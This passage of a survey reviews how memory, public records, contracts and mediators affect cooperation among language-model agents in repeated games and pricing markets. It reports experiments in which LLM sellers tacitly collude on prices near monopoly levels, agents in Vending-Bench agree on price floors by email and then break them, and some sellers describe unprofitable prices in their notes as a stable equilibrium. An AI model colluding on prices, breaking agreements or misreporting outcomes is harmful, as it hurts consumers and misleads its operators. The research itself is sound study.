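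The agents could also walk away, which players in an ordinary repeated game cannot do. When two defectors met, both lost points, whereas an agent with no neighbours lost nothing. In the main version, the average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 2.5 as memory grew from zero encounters to three.

Assigned personalities made the decline much steeper. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that disagreeable or anxious agents start defecting, and that distrust then spreads through memory. This is plausible, though the experiment without personalities had only three trials per condition, compared with ten in the main experiment. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite trend for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, which cooperated about 28 per cent of the time when it remembered no encounters and more often with longer memory. The revised paper omits these results pending further validation,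 so they are weak evidence that the direction of the effect depends on the model.

### People with a limited record

Experimenters cannot erase people's memories, but in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) limited how much history players could use. They divided 368 students into groups of eight to play the prisoner's dilemma with the slot game's payoffs. In every round, each student played a random, anonymous member of the group. The screen showed what the two had done in their last zero to four meetings, and students had no other way of knowing whom they faced.

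Cooperation began at about 50 per cent in every condition. It fell to about 10 per cent when no past meetings were shown, but eventually exceeded 50 per cent when one to four were shown. It was highest, at about 60 per cent, with two. This was significantly higher than with none or four, but not significantly higher than with one or three.

The students without a record could still learn from experience that cooperating didn't benefit them, which is probably why their cooperation declined over the session. A stateless language model cannot learn this way, so its cooperation rate depends only on its training and prompt.

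The students who saw longer records were less likely to defect after unbroken mutual cooperation. But after unbroken defection, those who saw more than one meeting were less likely to try cooperating again. They also reacted more strongly to a partner's defections than to its cooperation.

*The Memory Curse* reads too much into this experiment in citing it as evidence that historical noise overwhelms people who have an excessively long memory. Four meetings are few enough for anyone to take in. Ma and colleagues' model predicts a further decline with longer records, but they did not test this.

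### More possible outcomes, but no guarantee of a good one

These declines are consistent with the theory of repeated games. Suppose two players sustain cooperation in equilibrium by responding only to the last two rounds, and their developers then give both of them a record of the last 80. Neither player gains by responding to rounds that the other ignores, so the old strategies are still an equilibrium. A longer record can therefore add outcomes that players can sustain, but it cannot remove any. Barlo and colleagues showed that extending one-round recall sometimes does add outcomes.

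Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every length, and the theory does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach. A long record can make either pattern hard to leave. For example, a player might cooperate if its partner did so in at least half of the visible rounds, the rule Ma and colleagues used to identify conditional cooperators among their students. If the record contains 80 rounds of cooperation, a single defection does not change what this player does. If it contains 80 rounds of defection, the partner must cooperate 40 times before the player cooperates. With a two-round record, one cooperative move is enough.

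In the slot game, each unreturned cooperative move lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1, and each later round of mutual cooperation yields 1 more than mutual defection. Ending a spell of defection is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least 1/2 with a two-round record, but δ must be at least about 0.983 with an 80-round record. This could explain why outcomes varied more between runs when records were long. In the public goods game, the standard deviation of Llama 4 Scout's contribution rate rose from 0.2 points with two visible rounds to 24 points with 80.

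Liu and colleagues' prompts gave a 99 per cent chance of continuing, so even 40 unreturned cooperative moves would have been worth making. In a trust-game example with 80 rounds visible, Gemma did not try cooperating. Its stated reasons for defecting again in round 256 were its partner's repeated defection and a steady 4 points. With only two rounds visible, it had switched to cooperation to break a similar pattern. A long record of mutual defection is poor evidence that a partner would refuse to cooperate, because it contains few or no cooperative moves for the partner to return.

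Players with a long record can still be forgiving. Glynatsi and colleagues' formula for strategies that count defections implies that, in the slot game, a player who remembers 80 rounds can deter cheating by lowering its chance of cooperating by as little as 0.6 percentage points for each remembered defection. Such a player would still cooperate half the time after 80 defections in a row, so two of them would soon return to cooperation.

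Evolutionary models suggest one way players might come to use long memories well. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, find that longer memory makes cooperation easier to evolve, especially in small groups, because it creates more ways to keep cooperation stable. Of the language models in these experiments, only the retrained Mistral had been through a comparable process in the games it played, and its training rewarded a style of reasoning rather than success over hundreds of rounds.

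## Notes and price histories in language-model markets

The games described so far gave language models a few actions with known payoffs. A seller chooses from a wide range of prices and usually doesn't know how customers will respond. It can use its record of past prices to reward or punish a rival for what the rival charged, and also to learn which prices are profitable, which even a seller without rivals needs to know. If a change in memory changes prices, either use could be responsible.

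Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had to supply a record of past periods through the prompt, because each call to the model is a separate computation. Before every pricing decision, their software gave the model a table of up to 100 past periods, with both sellers' prices and the model's own sales and profits. It also supplied two short files, one for plans and one for insights, that the model had written in the previous period. The prompt described them as written by "a previous copy of yourself". The model then replaced both files with new versions and chose a price.

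A seller can look back 100 rounds in the table, and it can preserve older events in the files for as long as it keeps copying them into its new notes.

### Prices with two sellers

Fish and colleagues used the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. If each item costs $1 to make, the one-round equilibrium price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. Both sellers used GPT-4, and each run lasted 300 periods. The researchers instructed the sellers to seek the highest long-run profit but did not explain how demand worked or tell them that the rival was a program. In one version, the profit prompt, they added a warning against actions that undermine profitability. In another, the undercutting prompt, they noted that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. They ran each version 21 times.

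Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Over the last 50 periods, sellers with the undercutting prompt charged $1.69 on average, about halfway between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. Sellers with the profit prompt charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their combined profits were close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72. The language models reached these prices within 300 periods, far fewer than Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners took to settle.

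Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same prompts, price table and notes. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, but they were less extreme. About 76 per cent of runs with that prompt ended above the one-round equilibrium price, and only 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the equilibrium, so a long record and notes don't guarantee high prices. When Garra reduced sellers' profits by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging, prices under the profit prompt fell close to the equilibrium.

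### How sellers responded to a rival's price

To look for rewards and punishments, Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period. They used only periods after the first 100, when every seller had a full table. For the profit prompt, the result was

price now = constant + 0.48 × own last price + 0.10 × rival's last price,

with a separate constant for each seller in each run. If a rival lowers its price by 10 cents for one period, the seller will charge about 1 cent less in the next period, half a cent less in the one after, and about 2 cents less in total. With the undercutting prompt, the two coefficients were 0.28 and 0.02, and the second was barely distinguishable from zero. Fish and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with punishments that gradually fade.

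This is weak evidence of punishment, however. Under the market's demand formula, a seller that always chose the most profitable reply to its rival's current price would lower its own price by about 4 cents after a 10-cent cut, which is more than these sellers did. Their response is also too small to deter a cut. If both sellers charge $1.80, one that drops to $1.70 for a single period raises its profit from about $32.70 to $35.50, and then loses only about $1.10 from its rival's later response. These are average responses in ordinary play, though, and the sellers might respond more strongly to a large, deliberate cut like the ones Calvano and colleagues forced on their algorithms.

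### Rewriting a seller's notes

A second experiment tested directly whether the notes influenced prices. Fish and colleagues restored finished runs to an earlier period, changed one seller's notes but not the price table, and asked the model for a new price. They erased the seller's insights and replaced its plan with one of three sentences about avoiding a price war, all taken from plans that sellers had written. They did this with each sentence, for both sellers in all 42 runs and for every period from 2 to 13, which produced 3,024 new prices.

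The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. In a parallel test, sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both tests erased the insights, so erasure alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

Sellers with identical price records charged different prices because their notes differed, which is direct evidence that their strategy depends partly on stored text. The notes had the largest effect when they went against the prompt. The sentences about price wars raised prices by 0.058 under the undercutting prompt but only 0.020 under the profit prompt, perhaps because sellers with the profit prompt were already avoiding price wars.

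The experiment measured only the next price, and only in early periods, when the table had at most 12 rows and the notes may have mattered most. It doesn't show how much the notes contributed to the high prices at the end of a run. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the sellers' plans mentioned a price war, although 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

### Shortening, summarising and hiding the history

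In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to removing the price history. They placed two sellers running Gemini 3 Flash in the same market and varied what the sellers could see. The price index in the table is 0 at the one-round equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price. Each figure is an average over five runs.

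| Price history in the prompt | Rival's prices | Prices allowed | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 periods, in full | Shown | Any | 0.97 |
| 100 periods, summarised | Shown | Any | 0.53 |
| 100 periods, in full | Hidden | Any | 0.56 |
| 100 periods, summarised | Hidden | Any | 0.31 |
| 100 periods, in full | Shown | 21 fixed prices | 1.09 |
| 5 periods, in full | Shown | 21 fixed prices | 1.13 |

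Cutting the record from 100 periods to five did not lower prices. This fits the theory, since players who remember a single round can already sustain permanent cooperation. The sellers also kept their notes, so they could have written down anything important before it dropped out of the record.

Summarising the record had a much larger effect, and prices in all five runs ended below the range of the runs with a full history. The summary had one row for each price the seller had charged, with average sales, average profit and the rival's average price. A seller could still see which prices had been profitable but could no longer follow the order of events. If its rival's price had fallen, it could not easily tell whether the rival had started a price war or was responding to one. The loss of order plausibly explains the lower prices, because 82 per cent of these sellers' notes still discussed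 the rival, compared with 98 per cent with the full record.

The effect of hiding the rival's prices is less certain. The index ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93 across the five runs, and the top of that range overlaps with the results for a full, visible history. Sellers that had only a summary and could not see their rival's prices still charged prices almost a third of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price.

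None of these experiments isolates the effect of the notes or of the price history as a whole, because none takes just one of them away from competing sellers and leaves everything else unchanged. Fish and colleagues erased the notes throughout a run only in a market with a single seller. GPT-4 settled on the monopoly price there in all 12 runs with notes but in only 6 of 12 without them. It had no rival to punish, so the notes must have helped it find the best price or keep to it. Removing notes from competing sellers could therefore change their prices even if they had never used the notes to plan a punishment. A better test would compare sellers that have both kinds of memory, only the notes, only the price history, or neither, and would force one seller to cut its price in each case to see how its rival responded.

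The same uncertainty affects evidence from markets in which firms choose quantities. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with persistent memory divided markets without communicating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that each of the two firms withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Cost differences already give firms a reason to specialise, so the division alone doesn't show that they used memory to enforce it.

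### What sellers charge before they have a history

Lee's own experiment extended the market to four sellers, which lowers the one-round equilibrium price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Each seller was given a table of the last 20 periods and its own latest plan and insight, limited to 40 words each. Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four companies, with reasoning set as low as possible, and ran every market 20 times for 200 periods each.

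In the table, profit gain is defined as for the Q-learners and comes from markets in which all four sellers used the same model. The other columns combine all markets in which a model took part. An undercut counts as answered if the seller lowered its own price in the next period.

| Model | Average opening price | Profit gain | New undercuts answered, periods 2–30 | New undercuts answered, periods 31–200 | Notes mentioning a price war |
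|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 0.79 | 54% | 18% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 0.72 | 51% | 22% | 26% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 0.24 | 63% | 31% | 53% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.87 | −0.15 | 23% | 30% | 4% |

In the first period, the sellers had no price history or notes, so they set their opening prices without any memory of the market. In every run, Claude opened at exactly 2.50 and Gemini at 3.00, both well above the monopoly price. If an experimenter erased their memory after each period, they would probably keep charging about the same prices, so removing memory might raise prices in some markets.

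These prices usually fell as the sellers gained experience, but in 4 of the 20 Gemini-only runs they stayed at 3.00. So few customers bought at this price that each seller earned less than half the equilibrium profit. The sellers nevertheless described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. GPT's profit gain was also negative mainly because its prices were too high, averaging 2.62, rather than because of competition.

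Claude and Gemini sustained high profits with little immediate retaliation. After period 30, they retaliated against only about one in five new undercuts, although each undercut stayed in the price table for 20 periods. DeepSeek retaliated more often and wrote about price wars far more, yet earned much less when competing against copies of itself. The prospect of price wars may have helped keep GPT-4's prices high in Fish and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't seem to explain Claude's high prices. These comparisons are not conclusive. DeepSeek may have written about price wars because it was often in one, and the count leaves out retaliation that came more than one period after an undercut.

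Bichler and colleagues report a clearer example of unpunished undercutting, though from a single run. In their market, the cheapest seller gets every customer. One seller had the full 100-period record, and its rival had a summary that included the first seller's prices. For the last 100 periods, the first seller charged the highest price customers would pay. The rival matched that price two thirds of the time and undercut it by one step otherwise, which gave it 66 per cent of the profit. The first seller could see every undercut in its record but did not change its price.

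### When sellers differ

Sellers in a real market are likely to use different models, prompts and data. Mixing models did not consistently lower prices in Lee's experiment. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers together reached 0.92, more than either model reached among its own copies. When each of the four sellers used a different model, the gain was 0.02. This reduction is no longer significant after correction for the number of mixtures tested, though Lee calls it significant.

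In mixed markets, the models that priced slightly lower earned more. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini tended to set a high price, which the others undercut by a few cents, and it rarely responded after the opening periods.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that some differences between sellers weakened collusion considerably. They mainly used DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason before it answers, and made sellers patient or short-sighted by prompting them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

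| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| Two patient, with models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The result for unequal access to past prices is the most relevant to memory. Keppo and colleagues explain it with a model in which both sellers use grim trigger. A seller with poor information cannot reliably detect a price cut, so its threat to punish one is less credible, and the better-informed seller has more reason to undercut. The drop from 22 to 7 per cent fits this explanation, but it does not show that the sellers followed grim trigger, because the seller with less data also had less evidence about which prices were profitable.

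The short-sighted pair illustrates why memory is not enough when sellers have little stake in the future. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 sellers that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, and the average price hardly changed. This seems to be the opposite result, but the instruction did not say how strong the preference should be. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers to be paid sooner, and can still have good reason to avoid a price war.

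Collusion also failed to develop when Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learner. Prices ended 2 per cent above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8 per cent above when it was still adapting. Both sellers could respond to past prices, but they lacked a shared interpretation of high prices and sudden cuts. Pairing language models of different sizes did little to reduce collusion, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

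### Agreements by email

The sellers in these experiments could communicate only through their prices. But in Vending-Bench Arena, run by the company Andon Labs, AI agents operate competing vending businesses and can email each other. In the July 2026 round, agents agreed on price floors and then broke them. Fish and colleagues cite an Andon Labs experiment in which language models colluded through channels other than prices, and suggest that collusion in real markets could therefore be stronger than in their own experiment.

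Agents that make an explicit agreement can recognise a breach only if they have a record of what they promised as well as what happened. An agent that kept only the price history might treat a price below the agreed floor as ordinary competition.

The broken price floors show that a promise was not enough to bind these agents, but they don't show why. An agent might have lost its record of the agreement. It might also have remembered the agreement but expected the others not to notice the breach, not to retaliate, or to have too little time left for retaliation to reduce its profits much. To tell these explanations apart, we need evidence of what each agent had on record when it cut its price, and of whether the others then cut theirs in response to the breach.

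## Public records, contracts and mediators in place of an agent's own memory

An agent with no memory of its own can still have a reason not to cheat. Its next partner may read about the cheating in a public record, or an agreement may make cheating unprofitable in the same round. Contracts, mediators and programs that read each other's code need no history of earlier rounds.

### Punishment by strangers

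Suppose 1,000 delivery assistants play the slot game, paired at random each round. They can't recognise one another or see the other pairs' games. An assistant that is cheated probably won't meet the cheater again for a long time, and wouldn't recognise it if they did meet.

Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that such a population can still cooperate by using a contagion strategy, which Wolitzky (2022) describes in *Cooperation in Large Societies*. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, then defects against everybody. If one agent cheats, its partner starts defecting in the next round, and the two of them soon cause two more to defect. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. In the population of 1,000, about 230 agents are defecting after eight rounds, and almost all are after 13.

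The original cheat therefore suffers too, but only after a delay. With the slot game's payoffs, cheating is unprofitable if δ is at least about 0.93, compared with 1/2 for a fixed pair. Even with a million agents, the threshold is only about 0.97, because defections spread quickly. Contagion works without agents recognising their partners, but each agent must remember one bit, whether anyone has ever defected against it, so stateless agents could not use it.

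An agent that has just been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating, because defecting would spread defection that later reaches it too. Ellison's remedy is a milder punishment, for example one that ends when a public random signal prompts everyone to cooperate again. This also lets the population recover from a rare mistake.

Permanent defectors are a more serious problem. Wolitzky reports a theorem, proved with Takuo Sugaya, that if each agent has some small, fixed chance of always defecting, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population stay close to those of mutual defection, however patient the agents are. One more defector among thousands hardly changes how the others play, so an ordinary agent could defect all the time and still meet almost as many cooperators as before. Recognising partners helps if the same pairs meet often, because they can then use grim trigger on each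 other, but it helps much less if each pair meets only rarely. A large market of AI agents would probably contain a few faulty or hostile programs, so its members would need information about each partner.

### What a partner's record has to show

Suppose every assistant has a public record, and the rule is to cooperate with honest partners and defect against cheats. On Monday, X defects against a partner that cooperates. On Tuesday, Y meets X, reads X's record and defects, as the rule requires. X expects this and defects as well. On Wednesday, Z meets Y and looks up Y's record.

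| What the record contains | X's entry for Monday | Y's entry for Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own action | D | D |
| Both agents' actions | D against C | D against D |
| Both actions and the partner's standing | D against C, partner honest | D against D, partner a cheat |

When X cheats and Y punishes X by refusing to cooperate, a record that lists only each agent's own actions doesn't let a third agent, Z, tell Y from X. If Z punishes Y, then Y loses as much by punishing a cheat as it would by cheating, and would have done better to let X off. If Z spares Y, it has to spare X too.

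In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) distinguish first-order records, which contain only an agent's own past actions, from second-order records, which also contain its partners' actions in those matches. They prove that second-order records can support cooperation if agents stay in the population for a long time and recording errors are rare. In their construction, both agents defect whenever either is in bad standing, so the partner's recorded action reveals whether either was in bad standing. An agent that cheated has a reason to accept its punishment because it can return to good standing. According to Clark and colleagues, eBay's ratings are first-order, whereas Airbnb's users can also look up how a partner's earlier partners behaved.

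A second-order record can still mislead. If X cooperated on Tuesday out of spite, at a loss of 1, Y's entry would be "D against C", the same as a cheat's. Only a record that included X's standing would show that Y had not cheated.

First-order records do not sustain cooperation in the slot game. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by exactly 1 whatever its partner does, and its first-order record changes in the same way whoever the partner is. An agent that strictly prefers to cooperate with an honest partner must therefore also prefer to cooperate with a cheat. If all agents ignore their partners' records in this way, none has a reason to keep a good record, and all defect.

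Other payoffs leave more room for cooperation. Let g be what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, and l what it loses by cooperating with a defector, both as multiples of the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the slot game, g and l are both 1. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, study a rule under which two agents cooperate only if each has fewer than K recorded defections. With a suitable K, the rule can work if g < l/(1 + l). An agent then gives up considerably more by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator, so it can strictly prefer to treat them differently. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, up to about 71 per cent of long-lived agents can cooperate when errors are rare.

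*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) shows how to use first-order records in any prisoner's dilemma, by making agents indifferent between cooperating and defecting. For the slot game with δ = 0.9, one such rule is to always cooperate with a partner that cooperated last round, and to cooperate with probability 4/9 with one that defected. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff now by 1, but raises the chance that the next partner will cooperate by 5/9, which is worth 0.9 × 2 × 5/9 = 1. The gain equals the loss, so no agent has a reason to deviate from the rule.

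Indifferent agents, however, won't look up a partner's past if doing so lowers their payoff even slightly. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that Takahashi's result then breaks down, and uses communication between players to restore cooperation. For a language-model agent, every lookup takes time and adds text that someone has to pay to process. Heller and Mohlin (2020), in *Observations on Cooperation*, test such equilibria by adding a few agents that don't choose their best reply. With these agents present, if g is greater than l, only permanent defection survives as an equilibrium, however many past actions agents can see.

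It also matters who controls the record. In Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), players choose which signals about their past to disclose, and those who expect to stay long enough almost always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Problems can arise too when the other party writes the record. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 retaliated against bad ratings with bad ratings of their own, which would have discouraged cheated buyers from reporting. eBay ended this in 2008 by allowing only ratings of sellers.

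### An early test with language models

In a donor game, an agent decides how much of its resources to give to another agent, which receives more than the donor gives up. The recipient gives nothing back, so the donor benefits only if later donors learn of its generosity and reward it. This is called indirect reciprocity.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of language-model agents play this game for ten generations. Donors could see how the recipient had behaved in its last round, and similar information about its earlier partners. After each generation, the better-scoring half survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors.

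With the same kind of record, cooperation rose over the generations among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those running Gemini 1.5. Every population ran a single model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a mixed one.

The cause of the changes is less clear. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that the changes may come from a bias in how models rewrite strategies, rather than from the survival of successful ones. If Claude tends to write a slightly more generous strategy each time it receives advice, generosity would grow even if survivors were chosen at random. A control population in which survival is random would separate the two explanations, and the market study includes one in its own experiment.

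### New names

Even a perfect record does not deter an agent that can escape it by changing its name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyse a population in which any agent can take a new name at no cost. Each of their payoffs is 1 less than in the slot game, so their results apply directly to that game. In each round, a share α of the agents leaves permanently and the same number of newcomers arrives.

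Agents with permanent names can sustain cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. If agents can change names freely, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning under a new name and being treated like an honest newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with veterans, who sometimes defect in return. If α is 0.1, agents stay for ten rounds on average, and veterans have to defect in about 58 per cent of their meetings with newcomers. In slot-game payoffs, a newcomer then earns about 0.95 in its first round and a veteran about 2.06 in each round. A veteran that cheats gains 1 immediately. It has a 0.9 probability of still being active in the next round, when it would return as a newcomer and earn 1.11 less, so its expected loss of about 1 cancels the gain.

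Honest newcomers bear most of the loss, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. The average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.95, and to 1.89 if agents stay for only five rounds. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do appreciably better in a large population where agents occasionally make mistakes.

An entry fee could replace dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich participants from changing names might keep poorer ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that issues each person at most one name per community, without learning which name belongs to whom. In their analogy, the applicant seals a chosen name in an envelope lined with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that signature and signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the name. Other members refuse to cooperate with anyone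 whose name lacks the intermediary's signature. With AI agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, because an operator can start another copy of a program for almost nothing.

### A registry for AI agents

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services, and its reputation registry records the scores clients give the agent. A purchasing agent with no memory could in principle use these registries to check a supplier's agent before paying in advance. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, had not opened by May 2026.

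The first two registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registries' entries on three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
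| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using another address. Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for a service but rarely do. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements showing that one top score is enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. It proposes ignoring global scores and limiting how much an agent can pay through a network of trust, so that a cheat cannot raise the limit by inventing more identities.

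Identities are also easy to obtain. The standard allows an agent several registrations, and each is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer could acquire somebody else's good reputation. The forum post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes an agent with three identities and three scores on different blockchains, and no proof on any of the blockchains that the identities belong to the same agent. Such an agent could cheat on one blockchain and keep a clean record on the other two.

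A score also doesn't record how the client behaved. A supplier's agent that withheld goods from a client who hadn't paid might receive the same low score as one that stole the money. But the registry lets anyone append a response, which could supply that context if later clients read it.

Few agents do business through the registries so far, so the registries provide little evidence of how agents behave when reputations are at stake. Another forum analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, covered about 34,000 registered agents and found that 95 per cent had no clients.

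### Contracts, mediators and programs that read each other

A contract can change the payoffs of the current round so that agents don't need to know about earlier rounds. Suppose both delivery assistants sign a contract under which an assistant that defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
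| **First defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each assistant now earns 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperating the better choice. Two stateless agents can cooperate every time they meet by signing the contract again.

The purchasing agent and its supplier could do something similar with an escrow account. The purchasing agent pays into the account before delivery, and the account holder releases the money only if the parts arrive by the 10th, so the agent doesn't need to know in April what happened in March.

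This arrangement requires someone who can establish what the parties did this time and transfer the money, and a record of the terms that lasts until settlement. A promise alone, like the price floors in Vending-Bench Arena, doesn't change anyone's payoffs, so in a single round an agent would still earn more by undercutting.

A *mediator* publishes a plan, then follows it when acting for the agents that delegate their decision to it. In the slot game, the mediator could plan to cooperate for both assistants if both delegate, and to defect for an assistant that delegates alone. The table gives one assistant's payoff from each choice.

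| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the other assistant also delegates. Unlike a contract, a mediator requires no payments and no later check on what anyone did, because it makes the moves itself. But the assistants have to give it that authority and trust it to follow its plan.

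Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) showed that players can cooperate without a third party if they choose programs that read each other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*. The code replaces a record of past play because it shows in advance how the other player will respond.

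The rule of cooperating only with an exact copy of itself makes a program fragile, because an extra space in one program would make both defect even though they behave identically. For agents built on language models, reading the weights, prompt and surrounding software would not reliably reveal what an agent will do. The agent reading them would also need proof that the code it was shown is the code actually running.

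### Comparing the arrangements

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested several of these arrangements on the same models and games, but left programs that read each other's code to future work. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The games were the four that Liu and colleagues used in *The Memory Curse*, with the slot game as the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval*'s prompts left out the games' names and instructed each model to maximise its own points.

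Every model played every other model and itself, with three runs for each combination. In the repeated games, agents saw the last three rounds and were told that there was an 80 per cent chance of another round. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers always ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight, in line with that probability.

In two versions, agents changed partners and had public records of each partner's recent games. The simpler records listed both players' actions in those games, and the fuller ones added the histories of the earlier opponents. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design, all the agents voted, and they played a single round under the winning design.

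Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these arrangements can support cooperation in equilibrium. When play is repeated, this requires enough history and patience. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The figures for individual games are the paper's average payoffs converted to this scale.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
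|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner, repeated | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, simpler records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Changing partners, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

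Without any arrangement, only GPT-4o cooperated often. Models that saw no history cooperated much more in Liu and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, but they had been told in the prompt that the game would continue.

The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users keep switching to the models that earned more. All six models start with equal shares, and the models that earn more gain share over 1,000 steps. With a repeated partner, this raised the average from 0.59 to 0.99, because the models that gained share were the ones that cooperated with each other. With no arrangement, selection removed the little cooperation there was. The simulation only redistributes shares among six fixed models, so it doesn't show whether a new model designed to exploit the others could succeed. Tewolde and colleagues did not run it for public records, because agents there play against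 a changing mix of partners rather than in fixed match-ups.

Public records did surprisingly badly. Even the simpler ones were second-order, which in Clark and colleagues' theory is enough for cooperation, so missing information is not an obvious explanation. The models seem to have used the records poorly. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, although some of those partners may have been punishing a defector. Several models also defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so their records showed defections from the start. People may have similar trouble. *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which information about partners' past play did not by itself improve cooperation.

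Further tests in the prisoner's dilemma suggest treating the exact figures with caution, because scores changed with the number of rounds agents saw. With fuller records, the score was 0.54 for two rounds, 0.36 for three and 0.41 for four. Three rounds, the setting used in the main comparison, also gave the lowest scores for simpler records and repeated partners. Repeated partners still scored higher at every setting, between 0.77 and 0.85.

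With simpler records, the score also fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent, although theory predicts more cooperation. The scoring method could explain part of this drop. It gives later rounds more weight when the chance of another round is higher, so if cooperation declined during the game, the score would fall even if the models behaved the same way at both settings.

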